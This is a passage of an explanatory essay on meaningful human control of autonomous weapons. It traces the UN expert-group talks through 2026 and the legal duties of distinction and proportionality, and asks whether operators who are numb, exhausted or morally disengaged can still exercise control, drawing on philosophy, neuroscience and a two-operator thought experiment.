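# Emotional numbness, psychological strain and human judgement as limits on human control of weapons

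## What is meaningful human control of weapons, and what does it ask of people?

Meaningful human control is the idea that people must keep enough knowledge of a use of force, and enough judgement and power to intervene in it, to be responsible for it. The phrase entered international debate in 2013 as a response to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them. Diplomats, lawyers and engineers have since argued mainly about the machine, including how predictable it must be, how far it may travel and who can switch it off. They have said less about the operator, which here means anyone whose judgement forms part of a use of force through a machine, such as a pilot, sensor operator, analyst or approving officer. Any of these people may be too exhausted, isolated, stressed or numb to killing to exercise judgement well, and a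 rule that puts a human in charge then gives little protection.

In an ordinary case, an officer in an operations room has to approve or refuse an air strike. Her screen shows live drone video of a pickup truck beside a house, and an analyst has identified the two men loading it as fighters. The truck may leave in a few minutes. Before she approves the strike, she has to notice a third figure in the doorway, perhaps a child, and washing on the roof, which suggests that a family lives there. She has to know how far the weapon's fragments travel, whether anyone can steer the weapon away after release, what the analyst's identification is based on, and how old it is. Then she must weigh the value of stopping the truck against the harm to whoever is in the house. Until impact, she must also be able to stop the strike, which requires a working abort command, time to use it, and enough alertness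 to see a reason to use it.

The noticing in this example is called moral attention. It means picking out the features of a situation that matter morally, above all that the people in it can be harmed. Some philosophers hold that nobody can do this without emotion. The log of the strike will not show whether the person who approved it paid moral attention, because a considered approval and a reflexive one are recorded in the same way.

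### From a campaign phrase to the UN talks

The British campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into use in 2013. It wanted such control "over individual attacks", so a general's approval of a whole campaign would not be enough. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016) gave the fullest early account of the idea. Heather Roff, a researcher at Oxford and Arizona State University, and Richard Moyes, Article 36's managing partner, wrote it for diplomats about to meet in Geneva.

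Roff and Moyes started from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second is that someone who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any substantive sense. Meaningful human control therefore included a psychological condition from early on, though Roff and Moyes did not ask what makes people lose cognitive clarity.

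Their account of control has four elements:

- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent;
- accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use;
- timely human action, and a potential for timely intervention;
- accountability to a certain standard.

Only the first of these concerns the technology, while the others depend on what somebody knows, does or is accountable for. Roff and Moyes asked for interfaces designed "for the practical user and not for an ideal user in a lab". They were looser on intervention, since "timely" could mean anything from picoseconds to days, and where a system acts too fast for a person to step in, they allowed another system or process to do so. They also treated "meaningful" as a placeholder, because policymakers still had to decide how much control was enough.

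They insisted that control operate at the tactical level, attack by attack, because that is the lowest level at which somebody must make a legal judgement. A weapon, in their view, may not move from one attack to the next unless a human orders it to. They worried that autonomy would lead people to stretch the word "attack" to cover a whole region for a week, and that the commander would then know almost nothing about the places where force would be used. They admitted that the law sets no practical limits on how long an attack may last or how far apart its targets may be. This large gap directly affects the operator, because a person who can watch one house closely for four minutes cannot watch a district that closely for a month.

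They wrote for diplomats meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. A Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) later took over the work, and there "context-appropriate human judgement and control" replaced "meaningful". The UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026) lists a discussion of "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" among the events around the group's last session.

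### In, on and off the loop

A simpler vocabulary sorts weapons by the person's role. A weapon with a human "in the loop" waits until somebody approves the target. One with a human "on the loop" acts by itself while somebody watches and can override it. One with the human "off" or "out of" the loop has no supervision after activation. Weapons that can work without target-by-target approval are not new. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Sari, 2026) lists the Goalkeeper naval gun, the Israeli Harpy and Harop munitions, which circle an area before striking, and the German MANTIS system for shooting down incoming rockets and shells.

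The officer with the truck on her screen is in the loop, and so is Roff and Moyes's button-presser. Being in the loop means having a place in the procedure, which a person can have without thinking. Michael Boardman and Fiona Butcher, of the British defence ministry's science laboratory, come closer to a working requirement. They want systems that allow people to intervene and that "require their input in specific steps of the targeting cycle", as quoted in JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026).

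A human on the loop faces a different difficulty, which is that there may be too little time to intervene. In the group's final week, at the turn of August and September 2026, states discussed whether a person should be able to give effect to their judgement throughout a weapon's operation, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript. Singapore's delegate gave the example of air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and a human is unlikely to have the cognitive ability to intervene meaningfully in that time. The point about human limits is sound. Singapore concluded that the requirement should be dropped, but one could as easily conclude that such weapons need tighter limits before anyone turns them on.

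Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, raised the underlying question in 2025. He asked delegations whether the law always requires direct oversight while a weapon selects and engages a target, or whether people can exercise control earlier and indirectly. The answer affects which skills people need. Someone controlling a weapon during an attack must be vigilant and perceive things quickly, while someone planning its use must imagine, perhaps days ahead, who might walk into the area.

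These talks would not cover the officer's strike if her weapon could do nothing without her. An early working definition, which Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) welcomed, covered weapons that after activation "can select and engage a target" without further intervention by an operator. Later drafts added "identify". In den Bosch told delegates on 4 September 2026, according to that day's United Nations transcript, that the definition depends on a system's capability and not its primary function, so a weapon that could do all this alone would meet it even if its crew approved every target. AI decision support software, which gathers intelligence and proposes targets for a person to accept or reject, does not meet the definition on its own. The law of armed conflict applies whether or not a system meets the definition.

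### The legal duties

International humanitarian law, the rules for conduct in war, places three duties on those who plan or decide on an attack. The main written source of these duties is Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. Some states, including the United States and Türkiye, have not joined it but accept many of the same rules on other grounds.

Distinction is the duty to attack only fighters and military objectives, and never civilians or people who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Meeting it depends largely on what the operator perceives, and the facts can change while they watch. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that becomes a target while it carries soldiers, then goes back to carrying only civilians before the strike arrives.

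The proportionality rule forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. No formula converts one into the other, and both are forecasts. For example, an officer might have to compare a guess about the people in a house with a guess about what a truck would have done next if it had not been attacked.

Article 57 of the Protocol requires attackers to take precautions, including constant care to spare civilians. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that limit civilian harm, give warning where circumstances permit, and call the attack off if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. Roff and Moyes infer from the article that its drafters expected people to exercise judgement and will anew in each attack. Of these precautions,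 the duty to call an attack off is the most relevant to the operator's state of mind, because it requires her to keep watching after she has decided to attack.

Lawyers judge these decisions against those of a hypothetical "reasonable commander", a standard suggested in 2000 by a committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the UN war crimes tribunal. In 2003, in the case of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the same tribunal asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances would have expected, making reasonable use of the information available. The test protects commanders from being judged in hindsight, but it presumes that they are able to make reasonable use of information. It is open to argument whether an officer's exhaustion is part of her "circumstances" and so lowers what the law may expect of her. The better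 reading is that it does not, because otherwise an army could relax the standard by overworking its staff.

Humans must control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, which means being able to anticipate, direct and limit them. According to the United Nations transcript, the ICRC's delegate said in the September debate that humanitarian law does not necessarily demand direct human control over the weapon itself.

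### What the UN texts contain

The expert group worked from a "rolling text" that its chair revised between sessions. A version from November 2024, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* summarises it, included a prohibition on employing autonomous weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement. By the following year the wording was milder. In the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, such judgement and control "is needed" to ensure that the use and effects of the weapons comply with international law, and states "should" ensure it through measures that include these:

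- people operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations and has due regard for ethical considerations;
- those responsible can adequately anticipate and control its effects, for example by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements;
- the system cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention;
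- somebody can deactivate it in time, or it can destroy or neutralise itself;
- it works within a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects.

Most of these measures constrain the weapon. Under other provisions of the December draft, states should provide guidance, training and instructions for operators and the chain of command, along with understandable interfaces. They should also mitigate automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and miss what it has not flagged. The draft contains nothing on fatigue, stress, workload or mental health. Its training provisions cover the capabilities and limitations of the weapon's autonomous functions, but not those of the personnel themselves.

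States disagreed during 2026 over how much human control the text should require. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that several states at the March session pressed for binding language that would require human judgement and control throughout a weapon's life. In the final week, the dispute was about word order. The chair proposed "control and human judgment". Israel's delegate supported the change, saying in the United Nations transcript that the older phrase encouraged people to read it as ongoing human control over the system. The United Kingdom also supported it, arguing that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that may be necessary. Bangladesh's delegate worried that human involvement would become "merely remote or procedural". In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous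 Weapons* (2026), a statement delivered on 1 September, Bonnie Docherty asked states to put "human" before both nouns.

A smaller edit may matter more for operators. The December draft required states to ensure, through testing and training, that people understood a weapon's capabilities, limitations and likely effects. According to the United Nations transcript for 3 September, In den Bosch told delegates that understanding is difficult to ensure, and that the new wording instead ensured that these "can be understood". He was right about the difficulty, but the requirement now describes a property of the weapon and its documentation, so a state could meet it even if the officer on shift understood very little.

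The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) confirms. The following week, In den Bosch presented it to the committee preparing the treaty's review conference. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he listed a definition of the weapons, the application of humanitarian law, a requirement for control and human judgement with measures to implement it, steps to reduce risk across a weapon's life, and measures on responsibility. He did not mention training or the fatigue, stress or mental state of operators. Such a general speech would probably have left out a training clause even if the report contained one, so the omission is weak evidence of what the detailed paragraphs contain.

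States agreed on the wording but still disagreed about its force. Shortly before the adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control, according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September. Russia told the preparatory committee that states should choose their own forms and methods of control. Austria regretted that a few delegations had forced late deletions. Human Rights Watch wrote in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report fell short of the progress made in the talks but was enough of a foundation to start negotiating a treaty.

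That negotiation did not start. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed launching it before the review conference met in November, and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted negotiations under way by the end of 2026. On 21 November, states agreed instead to spend two more years on the subject and to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules, the Associated Press reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026). Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. For now, the older duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions determine what an operator must be able to do, and each state decides how to keep its operators able to do it.

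### Five terms for what can happen to operators

Psychologists and psychiatrists distinguish between several conditions that people call "going numb" or "being traumatised" in everyday speech. Each condition could affect a decision about whether to use force differently.

Desensitisation is a weakening of emotional response after repeated exposure to the same kind of event. For example, an analyst's heart might pound during the first strike she watches but beat steadily by the fortieth. The change can be limited to that kind of event, so she may still be badly shaken by a car crash. Desensitisation is not always a defect, since surgeons and paramedics need some of it to do their jobs.

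Emotional numbing is broader than desensitisation. It is a reduced ability to feel or respond emotionally, and it can be a symptom of trauma or a way of coping. A pilot with emotional numbing feels little about the strikes he carries out or about his daughter's birthday. To others in the operations room, he and the desensitised analyst may look equally calm.

Moral disengagement involves thinking more than feeling. The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term for the ways people do harm without blaming themselves. They give the act a higher purpose or a bland name, compare it with something worse, pass responsibility upwards or spread it across a group, play down the consequences, blame the victims, or regard them as less than human. An approving officer who speaks of "servicing" a target, and who tells himself that the lawyer and the analyst made the real decision, is morally disengaged.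 His emotional responses may be normal, and he could talk this way on his first day, without any prior exposure.

Moral injury is nearly the opposite, because it requires that the person still feel bound by their moral beliefs. It is lasting distress from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates those beliefs. For example, a sensor operator is guiding a missile towards a parked car when a boy on a bicycle rides into view, too late for her to turn the missile away. The inquiry finds that she followed every rule, but years later she still believes she killed a child and doesn't think she deserves forgiveness. Clinicians use the term widely, but moral injury is not a psychiatric diagnosis in its own right.

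Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) is a diagnosis that a clinician makes against set criteria. The person has experienced or witnessed actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence. For more than a month afterwards, they have intrusive memories or nightmares, avoid reminders, suffer lasting negative changes in mood and belief, and stay on edge. A soldier who survives a mortar attack on his base, then relives it at night, avoids the spot and jumps when a door slams may have PTSD without having done anything he thinks wrong. Numbing can be a symptom, which is one reason people confuse the terms. The American Psychiatric Association's manual, DSM-5, also counts repeated or extreme exposure to the gruesome details of such events. Such exposure through electronic media counts only if it is part of the person's work, so an operator who has seen the killing only on a screen can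 still qualify.

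## Does control require the operator to feel anything?

An operator who has gone numb, or who no longer reacts to a strike after watching forty of them, keeps her place in the procedure and her working abort command. One argument for doubting that she keeps control runs like this:

1. A person controls a use of force only if they exercise moral judgement over it.
2. Moral judgement requires emotion, or at least moral attention.
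3. Operators can lose both emotion and moral attention through stress, exhaustion, numbing or desensitisation.
4. So a human can be present at a use of force, with full authority over it, and still not control it.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the "or" leaves open whether moral judgement requires emotion or only attention. If it requires emotion, a numb operator has lost control however carefully she watches the screen. If it requires only attention, she still has control as long as she keeps noticing the people who might be hurt, and evidence that operators go numb would show little about control without further evidence that numb people stop noticing.

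### Must control involve moral judgement?

A driver can control a car without thinking about morality, but the control that diplomats debate is narrower because it is meant to keep somebody responsible for a killing. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) based a philosophical account of this control on older work on free will. They start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that a person is responsible for an action if the process behind the decision responds to reasons and is the person's own. A man with agoraphobia may be unable to leave the house to help somebody in the street even though he knows he should, so his decision does not respond to a reason he accepts. A brainwashed person's decisions may respond very well to reasons, but those reasons are someone else's.

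Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn these requirements into two conditions, called tracking and tracing, that apply to a weapon and the people around it.

Tracking means that the behaviour of the whole system, people and machinery together, changes with the moral reasons of the relevant humans and with the facts that bear on those reasons. They spell this out with conditionals that the philosopher Robert Nozick devised to define knowledge. Suppose an officer relies on some method, such as a video feed with an analyst's commentary, to find out whether children are at a target. The method tracks the presence of children if both of these hold:

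- if children were there, the method would lead her to believe that they were;
- if no children were there, it would not.

One correct decision does not show that an officer is responding to the facts or that the weapon is responding to her reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that sorted photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without a mistake, but did it by detecting the snow behind most of the wolves. Similarly, an officer who approves every strike is right whenever the house is empty, but her decision does not depend on whether anyone is inside. Knowing the facts is not enough for control either, because the weapon's behaviour must also change when her reasons change.

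Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do, and that others may rightly blame them for its effects. The name comes from cases like that of a drunk driver, who is in no state to control the car when he crashes. His responsibility traces back to his choice to drink, knowing that he would drive. The condition fails if programmers know a weapon's limits but leave the moral decisions to commanders, who take on those decisions but overrate the weapon. By the same reasoning, a squadron commander who rosters a crew for a sixth night running, knowing that they can hardly stay awake, shares responsibility for what they miss.

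This account supports a weaker form of the premise that control involves moral judgement. Control requires the capacity to respond to moral reasons, which a person can have and disregard. If it required good judgement, any war criminal could plead a lack of control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the law and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. Her attack is under meaningful human control, and she is guilty of it.

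The judgement may also come from someone other than the operator, because a system can track the reasons of designers, planners or lawmakers. A strike could then count as controlled even if the operator was in a daze. That is plausible for a gun that shoots down missiles over open sea, where planners can settle most of the moral questions in advance. It is much less plausible for the officer with the truck on her screen, because the planners could not know who would be standing in the doorway.

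Neither condition mentions emotion, but the account does include psychological requirements. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a person who lacks "the psychological capacity to respond appropriately under the circumstances" does not have meaningful control, and they want people along the chain to be both able and motivated to prevent unwanted outcomes. Someone who thinks control requires emotion can reply that people who feel nothing lack this motivation.

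### What emotion might contribute

Greipl (2024) criticises lawyers' tendency to treat emotion as something for international humanitarian law (IHL) to restrain. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Rupture of the Rationalist Assumption of IHL Decisions*, she argues that emotions help people choose between competing values, as a commander must when judging proportionality. She cites the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who found that patients with damaged capacity for emotion also reasoned and decided worse, and she concludes that no rational decision is possible without emotion. If she is right, an operator without emotion cannot apply the law at all, so the case for requiring emotion can rest on the law alone.

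Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, gives emotion a different role, as a restraint on killing that the law would allow. In its example, a child points a gun at a soldier. Shooting the child may be lawful, but the soldier might remember his or her own children, hold fire and try to capture the child or go another way. This is an argument against weapons without emotion, and it supports human operators only if they still have some. Human Rights Watch acknowledges that armies try to train recruits into something like a "robot psychology", so that they can do coldly what would otherwise horrify them, but it replies that soldiers can still identify with civilians whatever their training. Emotional numbing puts that in doubt. The example also depends on which emotion the soldier feels first, because a frightened soldier might shoot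 sooner than a calm one.

Joanna Wilson, a law lecturer at the University of the West of Scotland, made a broader case in a 2025 post on the ICRC's blog. She argues that emotions prompt instinctive responses such as empathy and caution, which help people perceive nuance where distinction and proportionality are hard to apply. Caution may matter more than empathy for someone at a screen. An operator can feel uneasy about a scene and ask for another look before she can say what bothers her, even if she feels nothing for the people in it. Wilson concedes that emotion also leads to revenge killings and refused orders, and that people are capable of calculated cruelty. She cites lawyers, philosophers and strategists rather than experiments, so the claim that emotional operators perceive more remains a hypothesis.

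Wilson quotes Valerie Morkevičius, a just war scholar, who wants decision-makers to have "a soul, or conscience". Morkevičius writes that awareness of how fragile life is makes people treat killing as "a morally serious activity, not only for the other, but for ourselves". Many people will agree that a killing should weigh on whoever orders it, but this is a different demand from control. We may think less of a judge who feels nothing as she passes a long sentence, or believe that the defendant deserved better, but she has still decided the sentence and can still give her reasons.

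Judging that someone is in danger does not seem to require feeling alarm. An experienced surgeon can know that a patient may die, and act on that knowledge with great care, without any alarm. Some philosophers would disagree, because they hold that an emotion is itself a judgement that something outside one's own control matters. On their view, an officer who feels no alarm at a small figure in a doorway has not fully judged that a child is in danger.

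Van Diggelen, Metcalfe and colleagues (2023) take a more moderate position in *Role of emotions in responsible military AI*. They call for "an appropriate level of emotional involvement" from everyone in the chain of decision. The word "appropriate" leaves open the possibility that an operator may feel too much as well as too little.

### Killing as a routine

An organisation can also remove moral judgement from killing while its members' emotional lives remain normal. In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz (2023) respond to the hope that autonomous weapons will make war more humane by eliminating anger and fear. They grant that passion causes many atrocities, but add that some of the worst killing in history was calm and procedural, what the philosopher Jonathan Glover called "cold violence".

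They argue that systematic killing degrades the people it targets by sorting them into fixed categories they have no chance to dispute. American commanders in Vietnam measured progress by counting enemy bodies, and soldiers came to treat anyone in a conical hat or loose black clothes as a possible enemy. A US medic, Wayne Smith, said the body count amounted to "a real incentivizing of death".

Renic and Schwarz draw on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who in 1973 named three processes that weaken people's inhibitions against violence. Authorisation lets people leave the moral question to a superior, who may pass it higher still. Routinisation breaks the work into small tasks, so that people concentrate on doing each one well and seldom have occasion to consider the moral question. Dehumanisation excludes victims from the people to whom moral rules apply, and Kelman thought that it also diminishes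 the perpetrator, who stops acting on his own values. Renic and Schwarz find all three in the American drone programme. One intelligence source said that analysts dropped a hunted man's name and called him a "selector" before anyone had asked whether killing him was legitimate. Barack Obama said that the machinery had started to become "too easy" and that he had to impose reforms.

These cases show moral disengagement more clearly than numbness. An analyst who processes selectors all week might still cry at films and dote on her children. Therapy that deepened her feelings would do little for her judgement at work if the procedure never gave her a chance to use it. The historical campaigns that Renic and Schwarz describe combined cold procedure with racial contempt, quotas and orders to kill, so nobody can tell from them how much harm the lack of passion did by itself. Renic and Schwarz do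 not equate autonomous weapons with genocide, and they accept that human soldiers constantly fall short of the standards they defend.

### What people with damaged emotions decide

Psychologists can test the link between emotion and moral judgement more directly by studying people who have lost much of their social emotion. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) tested six adults with damage to both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes that is needed for normal emotion. A neuropsychologist rated five of them as severely impaired in empathy, embarrassment and guilt, and the sixth as less impaired. Their skin did not respond normally to disturbing pictures. Yet their intelligence was generally intact, and earlier studies indicate that people with this damage still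 know the usual moral rules. The researchers compared them with twelve people who had damage elsewhere in the brain and twelve who had no brain damage.

Everyone read 50 short scenarios and said yes or no to taking a particular action in each. Eighteen scenarios had no moral content. Eleven were "impersonal" dilemmas, such as turning a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one. The other 21 were "personal", such as pushing someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar. The three groups did not differ significantly on the non-moral and impersonal scenarios. On the personal ones, the patients' odds of saying yes were 2.8 times those of the healthy group and 3.3 times those of the other brain-damaged group.

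The gap came from 13 hard cases on which even healthy people disagreed, such as whether to smother one's own baby to save a number of people. In these cases, the odds ratios rose to 4.7 and 5.4. In the eight easier cases, such as whether to abandon a baby to escape the burden of caring for it, every patient said no. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients relied on explicit rules because they had no emotional reaction to guide them. The patients judged like everyone else when only the rule against harming people applied, but when it conflicted with the rule to save as many as possible, they chose to save the larger number more often than other people did.

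These results are less worrying for the officer with the truck than they first appear. A strike that may kill a bystander as a side effect is more like diverting the boxcar than pushing someone from the bridge, and the patients answered boxcar-type cases normally. Deliberately killing a civilian to save others would be closer to the push, but the law of war forbids that outright, and these patients still knew explicit rules. A "yes" in the hard cases is also not plainly wrong, since many moral philosophers would give the same answer. The experiment is therefore evidence that emotion changes some moral judgements, but it does not show that emotion improves them.

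The study was also small and used hypothetical choices. *The role of social cognition in decision making*, a review, notes that studies of moral dilemmas ask people what someone ought to do, with no consequences for anyone. The review contrasts this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other can accept, or refuse and leave both with nothing. When playing for real money, patients with the same kind of damage rejected unfair offers more often than other people, apparently out of exaggerated anger. The damage therefore does not make people calm and calculating. Hu and Jiang (2014), in *An emotion regulation role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in moral judgment*, add that the region's exact function remains unclear, which makes it risky to attribute any result to lost emotion alone.

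Later research has confirmed the basic pattern and complicated it. According to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage also tend to judge an act by its outcome and neglect the intention behind it, so they misjudge attempted and accidental harm. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, found the opposite tendency in patients with damage to the hippocampus, a region best known for its role in memory. These patients showed more emotional arousal than the comparison group, but this did not bring them closer to ordinary judgement, as they refused more often to harm one person for the sake of several.

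People without brain damage make a better comparison with a numb operator. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* links a milder version of the pattern to alexithymia, a trait that makes it hard for people to identify their own feelings. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* reports that healthy people whose skin responds more strongly to a dilemma are less inclined to endorse harm for the greater good. Emotion seems to discourage people from harming others directly, but people who have little emotion can still make moral judgements. Damasio, who co-wrote the 2007 study, told Science News in *Feeling Right from Wrong* that people can judge moral dilemmas by reason alone, by emotion alone or by a mixture. Greipl relied on Damasio's research to claim that reason cannot work without emotion, but Damasio's remark does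 not go that far.

### Is empathy a good guide anyway?

Paul Bloom, a psychologist then at Yale, argues that people should stop treating empathy as the source of goodness. By empathy he means feeling what another person feels. He distinguishes it from working out what someone thinks or intends, and from compassion, which he calls "a more distanced love and kindness and concern for others" (quoted in *The dark side of empathy*, Yale Alumni Magazine). In *Is empathy overrated?* (2017), he compares empathy to a spotlight because it directs attention and help to whatever it happens to fall on. *Empathy and Its Discontents* (Bloom, 2017) argues that empathy is therefore narrow and biased, takes no account of numbers, can motivate cruelty and aggression, and leads to burnout.

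These faults can easily appear in an operations room. The officer may feel for the child she sees on video in the doorway and feel nothing for the family asleep behind the next wall. If she hears soldiers from her own side on the radio, and the men in the truck may be about to attack them, her empathy for the soldiers will push her to fire at once. Bloom (2016) makes the same general point about empathy and violence in *Against Empathy*, a talk at the Carnegie Council.

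In a commentary on Bloom's article, Västfjäll, Erlandsson and colleagues (2017) argue that people should be just as discontented with compassion, his alternative, as with empathy. If they are right, an operator cannot escape bias by replacing empathy with compassion. She has to correct for it deliberately, for instance by counting the people she cannot see.

Bloom's argument does not justify numbness, even if we accept it in full. He objects to letting empathy decide. A feeling that draws the officer's attention to the doorway is still useful if she then looks elsewhere too. Bloom recommends compassion, which is a form of concern. An analyst whose heart no longer pounds during a strike, but who still cares very much whether the people below live, comes close to this. But the pilot who feels little about his strikes or his daughter's birthday may have lost compassion as well as empathy.

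### Attention in place of feeling

Arthur Holland Michel (2026) proposes a standard based mainly on the operator's attention. In *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, he proposes that "mindful human control" replace "meaningful human control", or at least serve as a test of it. He finds "meaningful" too vague and too passive. A state can set up a chain of command and install a kill-switch without requiring the person in charge to think about using it. A mindful operator is present, conscious and undistracted. She attends to what is in front of her, to the wider situation and to her own state of mind (metacognition). She notices when she is too tired or stressed to decide well, when she lacks information she needs, or when prejudice makes a certain kind of person look like a target.

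Holland Michel says emotion can cloud judgement, but he also fears that people who deal with the world through screens and algorithms will lose touch with the emotional and moral considerations that give their choices meaning. After a harmful attack, he would have investigators ask whether the operator was attentive, whether she acted with presence of mind, and whether she trusted the AI uncritically or dismissed it blindly. These questions are nearly all about attention, so an emotionally numb operator could satisfy them. He also suggests an interface that makes the operator confirm from another source that no civilians are nearby before she can approve an attack.

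He describes the standard as measurable but offers questions rather than measurements. The standard also relies on self-knowledge, and a person who has been numb for a year may have forgotten what she used to notice. He writes that nobody can rush a mindful act, so a crew with only seconds to respond would fail the standard unless somebody had done the thinking beforehand.

People can also attend closely for bad purposes. A burglar watching a house is present, conscious and undistracted. Moral attention requires the operator to see the child in the doorway as a reason against the strike. This is the strongest argument for emotion, because someone who cares about children will probably notice a child without setting out to look for one, whereas someone who does not care must remember to search. Operators can be trained to look for small figures, toys and washing lines, but no list will cover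 everything.

### How much would an operator have to lose?

The argument must show that ordinary service weakens operators' judgement deeply enough and often enough to matter, not just that their attention can lapse, as it would if they fell asleep. Fischer and Ravizza's theory suggests a threshold. Control requires only moderate responsiveness, meaning that a person recognises strong reasons, and acts on them, across a sufficiently broad range of circumstances. A tired analyst who overlooks an ambiguous shadow can still be in control, but not if she would also have overlooked a school bus, whether or not one actually appeared.

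The conditions that affect operators threaten different parts of control. Desensitisation may stop an operator's heart from racing while leaving attention as good as before, or better. Exhaustion weakens attention directly and can leave the operator easily upset. Emotional numbing may remove the wish to prevent harm, and with it the motivation that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want somebody in the chain to have. Moral disengagement undermines the tracing condition, because the approving officer no longer sees himself as responsible for the outcome.

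### Two operators

Suppose Marta and Joel, on separate shifts, each have to approve or refuse a strike on a workshop. Analysts have good evidence that a man inside is assembling bombs. As each operator watches, a woman and a small boy go in.

Marta has felt very little for a year, at work or at home. She sees the boy, judges that the strike would probably kill him, and refuses it, because the bomb-maker will eventually leave by himself. On another day, when the bomb-maker is the only person in the building, she approves the strike. She can explain both decisions and knows she would have to answer for either.

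Joel also sees the boy. A month ago he approved a strike that killed a child, and he has slept badly since. He keeps asking for another pass of the camera, though he cannot say what he hopes to see, until the authorisation lapses. Joel does the same thing on the day when the bomb-maker is alone.

None of the accounts above was written for Marta and Joel, and Bloom's is about good judgement rather than control. Applied to them, the accounts give these verdicts:

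| Account | Marta, numb but accurate | Joel, distressed and hesitant |
|---|---|---|
| Greipl: reasoned judgement needs emotion | Not in control, if she really feels nothing | Could be in control, though emotion alone does not guarantee it |
| Wilson and Human Rights Watch: emotion restrains killing | Doubtful, because she lacks the empathy they rely on | Probably in control, since his hesitation is the restraint they value |
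| Renic and Schwarz: systems can remove moral agency | In control only if the procedure gives weight to her refusal | The same |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven: tracking and tracing | In control | Not in control, because his response is the same whatever the facts |
| Holland Michel: mindful control | In control, if she knows that she is numb and allows for it | Not in control, unless he recognises his state and hands over |
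| Bloom: compassion is a better guide than empathy | Judges well without empathy, but may lack compassion | Empathy and distress have overwhelmed his judgement |

The tracking verdict is the most convincing for this pair. Joel's hesitation saves the boy on one day and protects nobody in the workshop on the other, and it doesn't depend on who is inside on either day. He resembles the man with agoraphobia, who sees the reasons but cannot act on them. But distress alone does not mean that Joel lacks control. If he had shaken, asked for one more pass, and then refused the first strike and approved the second, he would have been as much in control as Marta. The same would be true if he had told his commander that he was unfit to decide and passed the case to someone else.

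Marta's position is less secure than the table suggests, because the boy was an easy test. Everyone who trains for this work learns to look for children. Suppose instead that eight men walk slowly towards the workshop, carrying something long and flat between them. A colleague with ordinary feelings might sense grief in the way they walk and wonder whether this is a funeral, before she could point to any evidence. Marta might see eight men of fighting age and a possible rocket. If so, her decisions no longer track the facts that matter, partly because she is numb. But if she too stops, looks again and sees a body under a cloth, it is hard to say what control she lacks.

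## How do soldiers and commanders decide about force under pressure?

An officer watches eight men carry something long and flat, and senses a funeral before she can say why. She has made an intuitive judgement. If she then counts the men, looks for a graveyard on the map and asks an analyst what the object could be, she is reasoning deliberately. Psychologists often call these two kinds of thinking System 1 and System 2. System 1 is automatic, involuntary and almost effortless, and lets people hear at once that a friend on the phone is tired. System 2 is controlled, takes effort and draws on limited attention. People use it to multiply 17 by 24 or fill in a tax form.

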